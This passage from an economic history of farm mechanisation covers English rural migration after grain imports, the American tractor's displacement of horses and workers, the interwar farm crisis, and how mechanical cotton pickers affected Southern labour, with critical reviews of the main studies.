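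Landlords' losses also depended on where their land was. In the model, the effect of cheap grain on rents ranges from a 10 per cent fall in the parishes best suited to wheat to a 10 per cent rise in those least suited, partly because people leaving the wheat parishes need somewhere else to live. These differences are much larger than the average worker's gain of about 4 per cent.

### Who left, and where they went

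Between 1841 and 1901 the rural areas of England and Wales lost about 4.2 million people through migration, nearly two-thirds of them from the south. Towns gained about 3 million and the coal districts more than half a million. Over roughly the same period, the number of people in farming in Britain fell by only about 600,000, so most migrants cannot have been farm workers who had lost their jobs. Many were the sons and daughters of large rural families, for whom there was no work in the village.

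The migrants were mostly young, and women moved within the country more often than men. The average move between 1851 and 1881 covered 35 miles. Men from the farms went to the railways, docks, mines and building sites, and domestic service was the largest employer of women. In the wheat parishes, the share of employment in services grew, while the share in manufacturing changed about as much as it did elsewhere.

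Finding out whether migrants gained requires following individuals. Long (2005), in *Rural-Urban Migration and Socioeconomic Mobility in Victorian Britain*, searched the 1881 census for 168,130 males from a sample of the 1851 census, using their name, year of birth and place of birth. He found a unique match for 28,474. From these he selected 3,774 sons who had lived with their fathers in rural areas in 1851 and ranked their jobs in five classes, from professional to unskilled.

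Comparing men who moved to a city with those who stayed would be misleading if the more able men were more likely to move. Long therefore modelled the decision to move together with its results. He found that the movers were the best of the rural workforce and would have done better than the stayers even in the countryside. Moving still brought large gains for men from every class, and the stayers would have gained too, though less.

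The study omits men who moved to a city and died there before 1881, so its results leave out the worst outcomes. It also ranks porters and general labourers below farm labourers, so a ploughman who became a porter counts as having moved down even if he earned more. The evidence that men moved in response to expected gains disappears when Long defines cities as places of more than 10,000 people instead of 20,000, though his other main results hold.

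Leaving the land did not necessarily change a family's position in society. In *Like Father Like Son*, Zhu linked English censuses from 1851 to 1911. Correcting for errors in recorded occupations raised the estimated association between fathers' and sons' occupational status from 0.4 to between 0.6 and 0.7. At 0.65, a son whose father's status was 10 per cent below average would, on average, end up 6.5 per cent below it.

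Other migrants left the country. Dudley Baines, whom Long cites, estimated that about 15 per cent of men aged 15 to 24, taken as the pool of potential emigrants, left England and Wales each decade in the later nineteenth century. Long could not follow them, so his results do not show whether emigrants did better than men who went to Manchester or London. About 55 million Europeans sailed to the New World in the century after 1820, and some of them grew wheat that sold for less than wheat from the farms they had left.

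### Higher wages and shorter lives

Town wages were much higher than farm wages. Williamson estimated that unskilled urban workers earned about 70 per cent more than farm labourers in the 1830s, and that roughly a third remained after allowing for higher prices, worse conditions and differences in poor relief. Some historians see this gap as a sign that too few people moved. Long's finding that those who stayed would also have gained by moving partly supports this view, but some people may have preferred to stay near their families.

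They also had reason to fear the towns. William Farr, the statistician at the General Register Office, calculated life expectancy at birth in 1841 as 45 years in rural Surrey, 37 in London and 26 in Liverpool. Infant deaths account for much of the difference, so most of the extra risk fell on migrants' children, and a healthy migrant of twenty faced less of it than these figures suggest. Clean water and sewers had narrowed the gap considerably by 1911, but too late for most of the families who moved in the 1840s and 1850s.

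### How much was due to imports and how much to machines

Heblich and colleagues argue that imports, not machines, caused the decline of the wheat parishes. They point out that threshing machines had appeared decades before the two groups of parishes diverged. This is weak evidence, because portable steam threshers spread through southern England between 1851 and 1880, just as the parishes were diverging. Their argument from land use is much better. Machines that made grain cheaper to grow should have encouraged English farmers to plough more land, but farmers converted ploughed land to grass.

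The linked censuses give some idea of how many moves the imports caused. The table shows the additional moves from wheat parishes, relative to other parishes and to the 1850s, alongside the share of all matched men who changed district.

| Period | Men who changed district | Additional moves from wheat parishes | Additional moves as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1861–81 | 48% | 1.5 points | 3% |
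| 1881–91 | 31% | 2.1 points | 7% |
| 1891–1901 | 32% | 5.3 points | 16% |

The shares are probably too low, because imports also hurt grain growers in the other parishes and the comparison leaves out any effect common to both groups. But many people were also moving for other reasons. UKRI notes that migration from the country to towns peaked when farm wages were high, which fits better with workers leaving for better jobs than with farmers dismissing them.

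A separate calculation puts a rough limit on the number of farm jobs lost because fields went from grain to grass. Farms in the wheat districts employed about 1.5 times as many people per acre as those in the grazing districts. If all English farmland had been under cereals, turning 29 per cent of it into pasture would have cut farm labour by:

0.29 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 10 per cent

The number of farm workers in Britain fell by about 30 per cent between 1851 and 1901, so the switch to grass accounts for perhaps a third of the decline at most. The true share is lower because cereals covered well under half of the farmland. But both kinds of district had both crops and grass, so an acre of wheat probably needed more than 1.5 times the labour of an acre of grass, which would raise the estimate.

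The other two-thirds or so of the fall in farm employment came from farmers employing fewer people per acre of the same crop. Machines on English farms can explain only part of that, because town wages also drew workers away and farmers cut costs as grain prices fell. American farm machines also displaced some English workers by making imported grain cheaper, but cheaper transport accounted for more than half of the fall in the price of wheat.

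## The tractor and the workers it displaced, 1910–1945

Between 1910 and 1960, the tractor replaced the horse as the main source of power on American farms, and its engine made combines and mechanical pickers practical. The number of farm workers roughly halved over the same period. The tractor displaced some workers from the start, but it had saved fairly little labour and land by the time the farm crisis of the 1920s and 1930s began.

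### From steam to the Farmall

In 1900 horses and mules did nearly all the heavy work on American farms. Ploughing took the most power, and many farmers kept one or two extra horses just for that, according to economic historian William White's 2008 survey of the tractor's development. Engineers had been building self-propelled steam engines since the 1870s, but these weighed more than 30,000 pounds without water, sank into all but the driest soils, and occasionally exploded. Farmers used them almost exclusively to run threshing machines and to plough hard, dry ground. The first petrol tractors went on sale in 1902 and were nearly as heavy.

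The Fordson, which Henry Ford began mass-producing in 1917, was small and cheap. Tractors of its generation weighed between 2,000 and 6,000 pounds. Ford cut the Fordson's price from $625 to $395 in 1922. It could pull the ploughs and harrows that farmers already owned, but it sat too low to weed growing corn or cotton without crushing the plants. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, cites a 1922 estimate that tractors of this type could do 77 per cent of the field work for small grains but only 38 per cent for row crops. A corn farmer with a tractor still needed four to six horses for the work it couldn't do, and he could run the whole farm with five or six, so the tractor saved him almost nothing.

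International Harvester dealt with this problem by building the Farmall, which stood high off the ground and had adjustable wheels that ran between the rows. In 1921 its executives had voted to stop funding the project, which continued only because the company's president provided special funding. The company built about 200 trial machines in 1924 and began commercial production in 1925.

The Farmall also had a power take-off, a shaft that carried power from the engine directly to the implement behind. Earlier implements drew their power from a wheel rolling along the ground, so they ran only as fast and as steadily as the wheel turned. Rubber tyres, which manufacturers introduced in 1932, let tractors move faster, haul loads and travel between distant fields. They also reduced the vibration that wore out the machines. In 1938, 95 per cent of new American tractors had rubber tyres.

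Tractors spread through the Midwest in the order one would expect from these designs. Gross compared counties and found that between 1925 and 1930 the share of farms with tractors grew faster where more of the land was in wheat, while land in corn made no difference. In the 1930s, once corn farmers could buy general-purpose tractors, the pattern reversed. Farm size, credit, local wages and New Deal relief do not explain the reversal. Gross estimates that if the early tractors had spread as quickly in corn country as in wheat country, the Midwest would have had about a quarter more tractors by 1930.

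### Why farmers kept their horses

*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) compiles the figures below from farm censuses and engineering studies. The 1920 figure for horses and mules is an estimate, because the census counted the two separately.

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6% | about 93% | 11% |
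| 1930 | 13.5% | 80% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23.1% | 72% | 65% |
| 1950 | 46.9% | 54% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 72.3% | 31% | 97% |
| 1969 | 80.8% | 20% | – |

Larger farms bought tractors first, so in 1940 tractors provided almost two-thirds of the pulling power even though fewer than a quarter of farms had one. In the states from Minnesota and the Dakotas down to Kansas and Missouri, 45 per cent of farms had a tractor that year, compared with fewer than 4 per cent in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi.

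Four out of five farms with a tractor in 1940 still kept horses or mules, partly because tractors took over the horses' jobs one at a time. A farmer with a Fordson still needed a team for weeding, and one whose tractor had steel wheels needed horses for hauling. Olmstead and Rhode judge that most farms could not do without horses until the early 1940s.

The other reason was that horses became cheap. Horses work for many years, so when demand fell, the existing animals remained and their price dropped. After inflation, a grown horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. Feed became cheaper too, and both changes kept horses competitive for longer, especially in the South. Horse prices there halved between 1920 and 1925, before most southern farmers had seen a tractor that could work in cotton. Tractor dealers in California also shipped the horses they took in part-exchange to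 southern buyers.

Breeders cut back much faster than the number of horses fell. Olmstead and Rhode compared the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one. When the ratio of price to cost fell below one, buying a horse was cheaper than breeding one. They found that a lasting 10 per cent fall in this ratio reduced the number of colts, relative to the size of the herd, by about 7 to 9 per cent. By 1931 breeders were producing only half the foals needed to keep numbers steady, and working animals were getting older on average. In most years from the mid-1920s on, horses made up only 15 to 30 per cent of new investment in farm power. The number of farm horses and mules fell from 26.7 million in 1918 to under 3 million in 1960. Writers on automation sometimes cite this collapse as a warning for people.

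### The land that had fed them

A working horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. At the peak in 1915, horses and mules consumed the crops from 93 million acres. Farm animals accounted for 79 million of these acres, over a fifth of the country's harvested cropland, and animals in cities and mines accounted for the other 14 million. By 1960 the total had fallen to 5 million acres. Farmers also put cattle on most of the 80 million acres of pasture that working animals had grazed.

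The tractor gave American farmers a lot of extra land for food and cotton after the frontier had closed. Olmstead and Rhode think this "almost surely" lowered crop and livestock prices and contributed to the farm troubles between the wars.

The dates suggest that the effect was fairly small before 1930, since farmers freed most of the land after that. Feed land had fallen by 28 million acres by 1930, but 12 million of those had fed horses in cities and mines, which tractors did not replace. The other 16 million acres were less than 5 per cent of American cropland, and cars and lorries had replaced some of the farm horses they fed. The American population grew by more than a fifth in the fifteen years to 1930.

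### How much labour the tractor saved

Olmstead and Rhode estimated the labour saved in two stages. For the years up to 1944, they used a Department of Agriculture calculation. None existed for 1944 to 1959, so they calculated how many more hours the main field crops of 1959 would have taken at the 1944 rate of labour per acre. The result was 3.67 billion extra hours, of which 1.55 billion were for work before the harvest. They cautiously credited the tractor with three-quarters of the pre-harvest saving and none of the harvest saving, because combines and pickers were also spreading.

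| Source of saving | Billion hours a year |
|---|---|
| Field work, by 1944 | 0.94 |
| Caring for animals, by 1944 | 0.76 |
| Field work before harvest, 1944–59 | 1.16 |
| Caring for animals, less extra tractor repairs, 1944–59 | 0.58 |
| Total | 3.44 |

They then converted hours into workers:

3.44 billion hours ÷ 2,000 hours a year = 1.72 million workers

That is 27 per cent of the fall in farm employment between 1910 and 1960. Only half of the saving had come by 1944.

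The 27 per cent is a low estimate. Farm workers usually worked between 1,640 and 1,790 hours a year, and at 1,700 hours the same saving equals about 2 million workers, or 32 per cent of the fall. Olmstead and Rhode also give a more generous estimate that credits the tractor with all of the later saving before harvest and a quarter of the saving at harvest. Combining that estimate with the shorter working year raises the share to about 40 per cent. None of these figures includes the 1.1 billion hours a year that farmers no longer spent growing feed by 1944.

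These totals do not distinguish workers displaced by tractors from those who left for better opportunities elsewhere. Department of Agriculture surveys found that one of the tractor's main attractions was getting work done on time without relying on hired help. That could mean either that workers were scarce or that farmers preferred not to pay them.

Some of the people the tractor displaced were other farmers. In Illinois in 1916, about a third of the owners who said their tractors were profitable had taken on more land, 120 acres on average. In the Dakotas, 44 per cent had. Much of that land must have come from previous farmers. Using state data from 1920 to 1959, Olmstead and Rhode found that bigger farms were more likely to adopt tractors and that tractors in turn made farms bigger. Based on an average of about 1.8 workers per farm in 1960, Olmstead and Rhode estimated that at least 956,000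 farms disappeared because of the tractor.

### What it was worth to the economy

Steckel and White (2012), in *Engines of Growth*, asked how much poorer the United States would have been in 1954 if farmers had still relied on horses and mules. They kept the crop yields of 1954 but assumed that each acre needed as many workers and animals as in 1910. Of every 100 acres planted in this imagined economy, about 26 go to feeding the animals or fail. Even after giving up most exports, farmers have to harvest 382 million acres instead of 329 million. They need 14.4 million full-time workers, where the real farms of 1954 used the equivalent of 6.0 million. The saving in labour is:

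8.4 million workers × 2,000 hours × $1.65 an hour ≈ $27.8 billion

Adding the lost exports and some smaller items, then subtracting the cost of tractor fuel, gives $29.2 billion, or 8.0 per cent of gross national product.

Steckel and White consider this estimate conservative because it excludes any effect of machines on yields. If mechanisation caused a third of the growth in corn yields, as one older study estimated, the figure rises to 8.5 per cent. In other respects the estimate is generous. It includes the effects of combines and mechanical pickers with those of the tractor, and it attributes every reduction in labour per acre since 1910 to machines, whatever the cause. It also assumes a 2,000-hour working year, although their figures for 1910 imply 1,860 hours. Using 1,860 hours for the imagined workforce lowers the result to about 7 per cent.

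Olmstead and Rhode's 3.44 billion hours, valued at the same wage, would be worth only about 1.6 per cent of the 1954 national product. This is far below Steckel and White's 8 per cent because Olmstead and Rhode tried to isolate the tractor's effect, while Steckel and White measured the whole change from animals to engines. The 8 per cent is best read as a rough value for all engine-powered farm machinery.

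Both valuations assume that workers displaced by machines found other jobs at a factory wage of $1.65 an hour. That was reasonable in 1954, when factories were hiring, but in 1933 many of the same workers would have found no job.

### Hired workers, farmers and their sons

National totals do not show what happened to individual workers. French (2022), in *Essays in Labor Economics*, linked the 1910 census records of about 320,000 men who farmed or worked on farms to their 1920 records. He compared men from counties with higher and lower investment in farm equipment, measured by growth in the value of all farm equipment per acre. Fewer than 4 per cent of farms had a tractor by 1920, so the study concerns mechanisation in general more than the tractor.

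A simple comparison shows no link between investment and leaving farming. That could be because farmers invested most where farming was doing well and people wanted to stay, so French used land ruggedness as an instrumental variable. He measured how much elevation varied between points 10 metres apart on each county's most fertile land. Large machines work badly on rough ground, so farmers in counties with smoother fields had more reason to buy them.

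The table gives his estimates of the effect of one standard deviation more investment, a typical gap between counties. The last column gives the strictest level of statistical significance each result meets. Economists usually want 5 per cent or lower.

| Outcome | Effect | Significance level |
|---|---|---|
| Hired workers leaving farming by 1920 | up 9.8 points, from an average of 50% | 5% |
| Farmers and their families leaving farming by 1920 | up 2.5 points, from an average of 29% | not significant |
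| Yearly output per farm worker in 1920, after other costs | up $221, or about 20% | 10% |
| Pay in the new occupations of hired workers who left | down about 10% | 15% |
| 1940 wages of farmers' sons who worked outside farming | up about 17% | 5% |
| 1940 wages of sons whose fathers had left farming | down about 24% | 10% |

Machines displaced hired workers, while the farmers who employed them mostly stayed and produced more. French checked whether output per worker had risen only because the least productive workers had left. It had not, since dividing output by the number of workers in 1910 gave almost the same result.

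Hired workers who left farming generally moved into better-paid occupations, so the displaced men did not necessarily earn less than before. The new occupations paid an average of $1,046 a year at 1940 wages, compared with $777 for all hired workers, including those who stayed. The 10 per cent loss is relative to men who left farming in counties with less investment. It is an indirect measure because the census did not ask about wages until 1940, so French assigned each man the 1940 average for his occupation and county.

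Extra investment did not make men more likely to be out of work in 1920 or to move to another county. French suggests that displaced men crowded into whatever unskilled work was nearby and held down its pay. The loss shrinks by nearly three-quarters when he uses national instead of local wages for each occupation, which supports this explanation. The men might also have been less able than others who left, but they were just as likely to be literate.

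The effects on sons followed a similar pattern. French traced boys aged 12 or under in 1910 to the 1940 census. Farmers' sons from the counties with more investment had about half a year more schooling and earned more. The sons of men who had left farming earned less, but that result compares only families who left, and they may have differed in ways the census did not record. Machines had no clear effect on the wages of hired workers' sons as a whole.

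By French's own rough calculation, mechanisation explains at most 9 per cent of all exits from farming between 1910 and 1920, so most of the people who left would have done so anyway.

### Testing the instrument and the model

French gives two good reasons to believe that rough ground affected workers only through farm machinery. First, once he allowed for soil and climate, ruggedness had no relation to output per farm worker in 1900, before farmers had tractors, but a clear negative relation by 1920. Second, if flat counties were simply booming, white-collar workers and general labourers might also have changed jobs more often on smoother land, but he found no significant effect.

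The second test is weaker than it looks because the margin of error for those workers is about 6 to 7 percentage points either way, so it doesn't exclude an effect as large as the 3.8 points that French found for farm workers overall. The 1900 comparison can't rule out the effects of later changes. Crop prices soared during the First World War, and counties with smooth land may have been better placed to plant more wheat, which could have affected farm incomes and jobs directly. French's comparisons within states and his soil controls reduce this problem but don't remove it.

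The linked men make up about 6 per cent of those eligible, and Black men and men who could not read are under-represented among them.

French built a model in which workers choose among occupations each year and pass some of their skills on to their sons, and used it to weigh gains against losses. He simulated the lives of 30,000 workers with and without the new farm technology, keeping each worker's luck the same. Over their lifetimes, about 84 per cent were better off with the technology and 16 per cent were worse off. The losses came to 11 per cent of the total gain, and children bore about a fifth of them. Among adults alone, losses were higher, at 18 per cent of gains, because many children started work after the worst of the disruption had passed.

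These percentages are much less reliable than the estimates from the census. The model badly misses several of the facts French set out to match. He reports model values of 0.82, 0.41 and 0.57 for the shares of workers in skilled jobs, unskilled jobs and farming, which add up to far more than the whole workforce. The model also reproduces the number of hired workers who left only if their productivity in the mechanising region rises about seventyfold. It is plausible that most people gain and a minority lose heavily, but the 16 and 11 per cent are only illustrations.

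The study is a doctoral dissertation from Arizona State University, and no later version seems to have appeared. Its best-supported finding is that mechanisation made hired workers more likely to leave farming than their employers were. The evidence for lasting harm to the workers and their sons is suggestive.

### The farm crisis between the wars

French's first group of displaced workers left farming during a boom. High prices in the First World War had encouraged American farmers to borrow money and plough more land. The Department of Agriculture's index of prices received by farmers fell by about 40 per cent between 1920 and 1921. Prices recovered only partly before falling by more than half between 1929 and 1932, but mortgage payments did not fall with them.

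The Horse Association of America blamed tractors for many of the bankruptcies of the early 1920s. It argued that farmers had once raised their own horses and grown the feed, but now had to buy both tractors and fuel. Olmstead and Rhode think the burden was modest, because tractors accounted for only about 6 per cent of farmers' spending. But their figure is for 1955, when incomes were much higher. Farmers in North and South Dakota were among the quickest to buy tractors in the 1920s. Gross notes that wheat prices there had collapsed and mortgage foreclosure rates were near 50 per cent. The fall in wheat prices is enough to explain much of that distress without the tractor.

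Machines could still hurt farmers as a group while helping each one who bought them. Suppose better equipment raises total output by 3 per cent and, because people buy only a little more food when it gets cheaper, the price has to fall by 10 per cent to sell it all:

1.03 × 0.90 ≈ 0.93

Farmers together produce 3 per cent more food and take in 7 per cent less money for it. A single farmer is too small to affect the price, so he is still better off buying the machine. Steckel and White point out that this is why raising physical output shrank farming's share of national income.

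Lower farm incomes sent people to the towns in the 1920s, but after 1929 there were few jobs there. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, and the farm population grew by nearly two million between 1930 and 1933 as people stayed on farms or returned to them. The newcomers went mostly to poorer districts with few machines. Even in those years, the most mechanised districts lost farm jobs and residents, and many of the people who left ended up on worse land.

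Few farmers bought new machines in the worst years of the Depression. The number of tractors reached about a million in 1929, then levelled off until the late 1930s, partly because manufacturers kept their prices up while crop prices collapsed. Farmers began breeding a few more horses. Tractors already on farms continued to save labour, but a surge in machine purchases cannot explain why rural life became so much harder after 1929.

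### The argument over technological unemployment

The Depression made many people wonder whether machines had permanently reduced the need for workers. In 1930 the British economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" for the job losses that occur when ways of saving labour are found faster than new uses for it. He expected it to be temporary. The American economist Paul Douglas argued the same year that machines could not cause permanent unemployment, because cheaper goods would leave buyers with more money to spend on other things, and that spending would create jobs. Neither economist established how long the adjustment would take, which mattered most to people out of work.

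The Works Progress Administration, a New Deal agency that employed people who had lost their jobs, set up a research project to measure how machines affected employment. In 1936 its staff surveyed 3,363 farms, and French later used the results. The machine time needed for five main kinds of field work on an acre fell by 13 per cent between 1909 and 1919 and more slowly over the following decades. This measure leaves out hand work and the care of horses, so it is an incomplete guide to employment, but it does not suggest that field machinery was improving unusually quickly just before the Depression.

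### Did farm productivity help cause the Depression?

Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, has revived the idea that it did. He made the argument with Domenico Delli Gatti and three other economists in *Mobility Constraints, Productivity Trends, and Extended Crises* (2012). It starts from the arithmetic above, in which higher farm output lowers farm income. If people could move easily, enough of them would leave farming that incomes would recover. But they need money for travel, housing and often training, and falling incomes and land values leave farm families with less of it. They are stuck, and they buy fewer clothes, tools and cars. City wages do not fall quickly, so factories respond to the lost sales by dismissing workers. Anyone who does manage to leave the farm then finds no jobs in town.

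On this account, the economy could not recover by itself because the cause of the crisis, too many people in farming, kept getting harder to fix. The Second World War ended the crisis by creating factory jobs, and wartime spending paid to move and train the workers who filled them.

The argument explains well why farm incomes stayed low for so long, and farming employed more than a fifth of American workers, so it was big enough to matter. The argument's weakness is that cheaper food benefits the people who buy it. If farmers lose a billion dollars because prices fall, shoppers save a billion and can spend it elsewhere. Total spending falls only if farmers would have spent more of the money than shoppers do, or if the losses cause further damage through unpaid debts and failed banks. Some of this damage did occur, since most of the American banks that failed in the 1920s were small rural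 ones.

Timing is a bigger problem. Farm productivity had been rising for a century without causing a collapse on this scale, and it is hard to see what machines did in 1929 that they had not done in 1925. Even in 1930, only about one farm in seven had a tractor.

The main rival explanation is monetary. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963) that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, turned a recession into a disaster by letting banks fail. The stock of money fell by about a third between 1929 and 1933. With less money, most prices fell. Farm prices fell furthest because farmers kept producing when demand dropped, while factories cut output. Later economists also blamed the gold standard, which tied currencies to gold and limited what central banks could do. Countries that left it early generally recovered sooner.

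The events of 1933 help to distinguish between the two explanations. The United States left the gold standard that spring and the dollar lost value. Crop prices jumped within weeks, although farms had as many tractors and workers as before. Joshua Hausman, Paul Rhode and Johannes Wieland found in *Recovery from the Great Depression* (2019) that car sales then grew fastest in the places that gained most from higher crop prices, and that the response was stronger where farmers had heavy debts. The jump in crop prices supports the monetary explanation for their earlier collapse, and the pattern of car sales supports one part of Stiglitz's argument, that poor farmers were holding back demand for factory goods.

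The monetary explanation is therefore the better account of why the Depression began and became so deep. Rising farm productivity probably made the countryside more vulnerable to it by keeping prices low through the 1920s and leaving many families in debt. Its effect was greatest on people who needed to leave farming and couldn't.

People left farms when jobs became available again. The farm population fell by about six million between 1940 and 1945, as men joined the armed forces and war factories hired workers. The government was limiting tractor production to save steel and rubber, but the share of farms with a tractor still rose from 23 to 34 per cent.

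## Cotton-picking machines and migration from the American South, 1930–1970

Cotton growers in the South were among the last American farmers to give up mules and hand labour. People still picked almost the whole crop by hand in 1948, when International Harvester began selling a mechanical cotton picker. By the late 1960s machines picked about 90 per cent of it. Millions of workers, many of them Black, left the cotton fields in those two decades, and economists still disagree about whether the machines displaced them or replaced workers who had already left.

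### Sharecropping

A sharecropper worked part of a landlord's plantation for a year, usually with the landlord's mule and tools, and received a share of the crop, often half. In most Deep South states, the law treated the cropper as an employee. *Labor for the Picking* (Whatley, 1983) explains that the landlord owned the crop and the cropper could claim only part of it, as wages. Share tenants, who had some property, ranked a little higher, but landlords supervised both closely. In a sample from 1920–27 used in *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013), 45 per cent of Black farm operators were sharecroppers and 29 per cent were cash tenants, while two-thirds of the white operators owned their farms.

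Few planters used tractors before the 1930s, even though tractors cut the labour needed for planting and cultivating cotton by about 30 per cent. Planters wanted to keep families on the plantation all year because they would otherwise risk having nobody to pick the crop in the autumn. They therefore had little reason to buy tractors for the spring ploughing.

State laws also helped to keep labour cheap. Anti-enticement laws made it illegal to hire another planter's workers, and vagrancy laws made it illegal to be out of work and homeless. By 1900 most southern states had used poll taxes and literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting. Some planters kept workers by offering them protection from violence by other white people. Historians disagree about how much all this stopped people from moving, but planters clearly tried hard to keep their workers.

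### How the picker worked

Cotton bolls open over many weeks, whereas wheat ripens all at once. Pickers therefore went through the same field several times, pulling the fibre from the open bolls and leaving the green ones. Inventors tried suction first. Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton* describes a contest near Dallas in 1924 between an experienced hand picker and a mule-drawn machine with four suction hoses, each held by a man. After an hour the hand picker was more than 50 yards ahead, and his cotton was cleaner.

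The successful design used spindles, which are thin, barbed, rotating rods. As the machine moved along a row, the wet spindles caught the fibre and pulled it out of the open bolls. The brothers John and Mack Rust had a promising version in the 1930s, but it lacked a few important features, and the Depression was a bad time to sell it. In 1943 the War Production Board refused International Harvester permission to build a factory for its own picker. The company's engineers got good results by mounting a one-row picker on the back of a Farmall tractor and driving the tractor down the rows in reverse. Commercial production began in April 1948.

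Many growers in Texas and Oklahoma used a simpler machine that stripped everything off the plant, so the main studies of the spindle picker leave out those two states.

### Tenants lost their places first

Planters began replacing tenants and mules with wage workers and tractors in the 1930s, although informed observers in the 1920s had expected them to keep their tenants until somebody built a working mechanical picker. Whatley attributes the change to the Depression and to the New Deal's attempt to relieve it.

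From 1933 the Agricultural Adjustment Administration (AAA) paid landowners to grow less cotton. The economist Henry Schultz estimated the price elasticity of demand for cotton at only 0.12 for 1914–29, so growers as a group could expect to earn more from a smaller crop. The payments made land more valuable to its owner but did not guarantee tenants a share. Suppose the government pays a planter $100 to leave some land unplanted, and he owes half the money to the cropper who farms that land. He keeps $50 if the cropper stays. If he dismisses the cropper and hires day labourers for the land still in cotton, he keeps all $100.

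High local unemployment made it safer for planters to stop housing workers all year, because they could count on finding pickers in the autumn. They could then use tractors in the spring and save the wages.

Whatley tested the argument on 23 counties of the Mississippi Delta, the fertile plain along the lower river, and his model roughly predicted how many tenants lost their places. The match is less convincing than it sounds because he assumed that finding pickers became no cheaper and that every landlord followed the dismissal strategy, although some probably kept their tenants and shared the payments. He concedes that these two errors seem to have cancelled out. The payments also began during the Depression, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the displacement.

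The Supreme Court struck down the first Agricultural Adjustment Act in January 1936, but Congress passed a replacement that worked similarly within seven weeks. Few Black tenants could vote, and President Roosevelt needed the support of southern congressmen. Some tenants who remained on plantations now had too little land to live on and made up the difference with day wages.

### From California to the Carolinas

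Cotton-picking machines spread from west to east. The table combines cost estimates from Grove and Heinicke with adoption dates from Heinicke and Grove's *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (2008). Costs are in cents per pound of cleaned cotton, at 1960 prices.

| Region | By machine, 1949 | By hand, 1949 | By machine, 1964 | By hand, 1964 | Year the average state passed 10% machine-picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
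| West | 6.9 | 13.1 | 3.3 | 10.5 | 1951 |
| Delta states | 9.4 | 11.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 1953 |
| South-east | 11.1 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 1960 |

Western fields were large, flat and dry, and a mechanical picker could work about four times as many hours in a season there as in the South. In the Delta states, machine picking was cheaper than hand picking from the start, yet the average state took 14 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent machine-picked cotton. A major reason was that, until the late 1950s, southern growers still needed workers to thin and weed the cotton with hoes in early summer, and the same workers could pick it in the autumn. Once herbicides had replaced hoeing, growers had much less reason to keep those workers.

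Growers in the same region also mechanised at different times. The Hopson plantation in Mississippi picked all its cotton with experimental machines from 1944. Lee Wilson and Company, which had 50,000 acres in Arkansas, waited until the late 1950s. Some planters felt an obligation to their workers and bought machines only as people left.

Heinicke and Grove doubt that southern customs and racial laws did much to slow adoption of the mechanical picker once it was on sale. The Delta states reached 10 per cent adoption only two years after the West, while the south-east took another seven years, although both southern regions had segregation and similarly low levels of schooling. This comparison depends on the threshold, because at 20 per cent both gaps are about four years. Stronger evidence is that the average south-eastern state went from 10 to 90 per cent in only nine years.

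### Pushed or pulled

People who lived through the change disagreed about whether machines displaced workers. Planters in the Delta told researchers in 1954 that machines had not displaced a single family. In 1950, 75 to 100 growers in South Carolina bought mechanical pickers in case workers became scarce but went on harvesting by hand. Mae Bertha Carter, who had worked in cotton in Mississippi, remembered the machines' arrival as the time "we was told to leave the farm".

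Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, made the best-known case for pull. They jointly estimated the supply of and demand for cotton pickers, with higher wages outside farming reducing supply and cheaper machine harvesting reducing demand. They attributed 79 per cent of the fall in hand picking to outside wages and 21 per cent to machines. Donald Holley used much the same approach in *The Second Great Emancipation* (2000), but with a later starting date and different figures for the cost of machine picking, and attributed 60 per cent to outside wages and 40 per cent to machines.

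Both results are hard to reconcile with what happened to pay. Hand-picking declines whether pickers leave for better jobs or growers need fewer of them, but pay rises in the first case, because growers have to compete for the remaining pickers, and falls in the second. The real rate for picking 100 pounds fell by 31 per cent between 1949 and 1964, about twice as much as the price of cotton. Wages elsewhere may still have drawn many people away, but demand for pickers must have fallen by more than the supply.

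This reasoning has a gap, because growers paid by weight and yields were rising fast. People can pick faster where the cotton is thicker. At a rate 31 per cent lower, a picker needed to gather about 45 per cent more per hour to earn the same:

1 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 1.45

Hourly earnings may therefore have fallen much less than the rate. But a tenant farmer in Humphreys County, Mississippi, recalled that once the machines had arrived, hand pickers got only the ends of the rows. Pay by weight is good evidence that pull alone did not cause the decline, but it is not enough to determine how much of the decline came from push.

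Grove and Heinicke tried to measure each cause directly. They used yearly figures for 12 states from 1949 to 1964, for 192 observations in all, and built better estimates of the cost of hand picking and of what pickers could earn in other work. The cost of hand picking included recruitment, transport, food and housing as well as wages. The outside wage combined pay in the worker's own state with pay in the northern or western state to which most migrants from there had gone. They lowered this figure because pickers could not expect to earn an average factory wage. They also included cotton prices, yields and government limits on planting.

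Their simplest version is one equation for the number of bales picked by hand. The cost of machine harvesting fell by 4.04 per cent a year, and each 1 per cent fall reduced hand picking by about 1.29 per cent:

4.04 × 1.29 ≈ 5.2 per cent a year

Hand picking fell by 9.3 per cent a year, and cheaper machines account for about 56 per cent of that decline. The table gives results from four versions of the model. A minus sign means the factor increased hand picking.

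| Version | Cheaper machines | Lower cotton prices | Higher outside wages | Higher yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and demand, yields in both | 47% | 3% | 4% | −24% |
| Supply and demand, yields in supply only | 10% | 4% | 26% | −27% |
| Single equation | 56% | 9% | −7% | −39% |
| Single equation, allowing for shocks in each year | 65% | 17% | −4% | −32% |

The second row uses Peterson and Kislev's choice of variables and roughly reproduces their result, since a split of 26 to 10 is close to three-quarters and one-quarter. Even then, outside wages explain only about a quarter of the whole decline, whereas Peterson and Kislev's 79 per cent was a share of the combined effect of only two causes. The second row also assumes, implausibly, that a heavier crop attracts more pickers without increasing growers' demand for them.

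Peterson and Kislev had weaker data too. Their study starts in 1930, 18 years before the machine was on general sale, so they had to estimate the price of machine picking in the early years by assuming that it had kept a constant ratio to the price of harvesting wheat.

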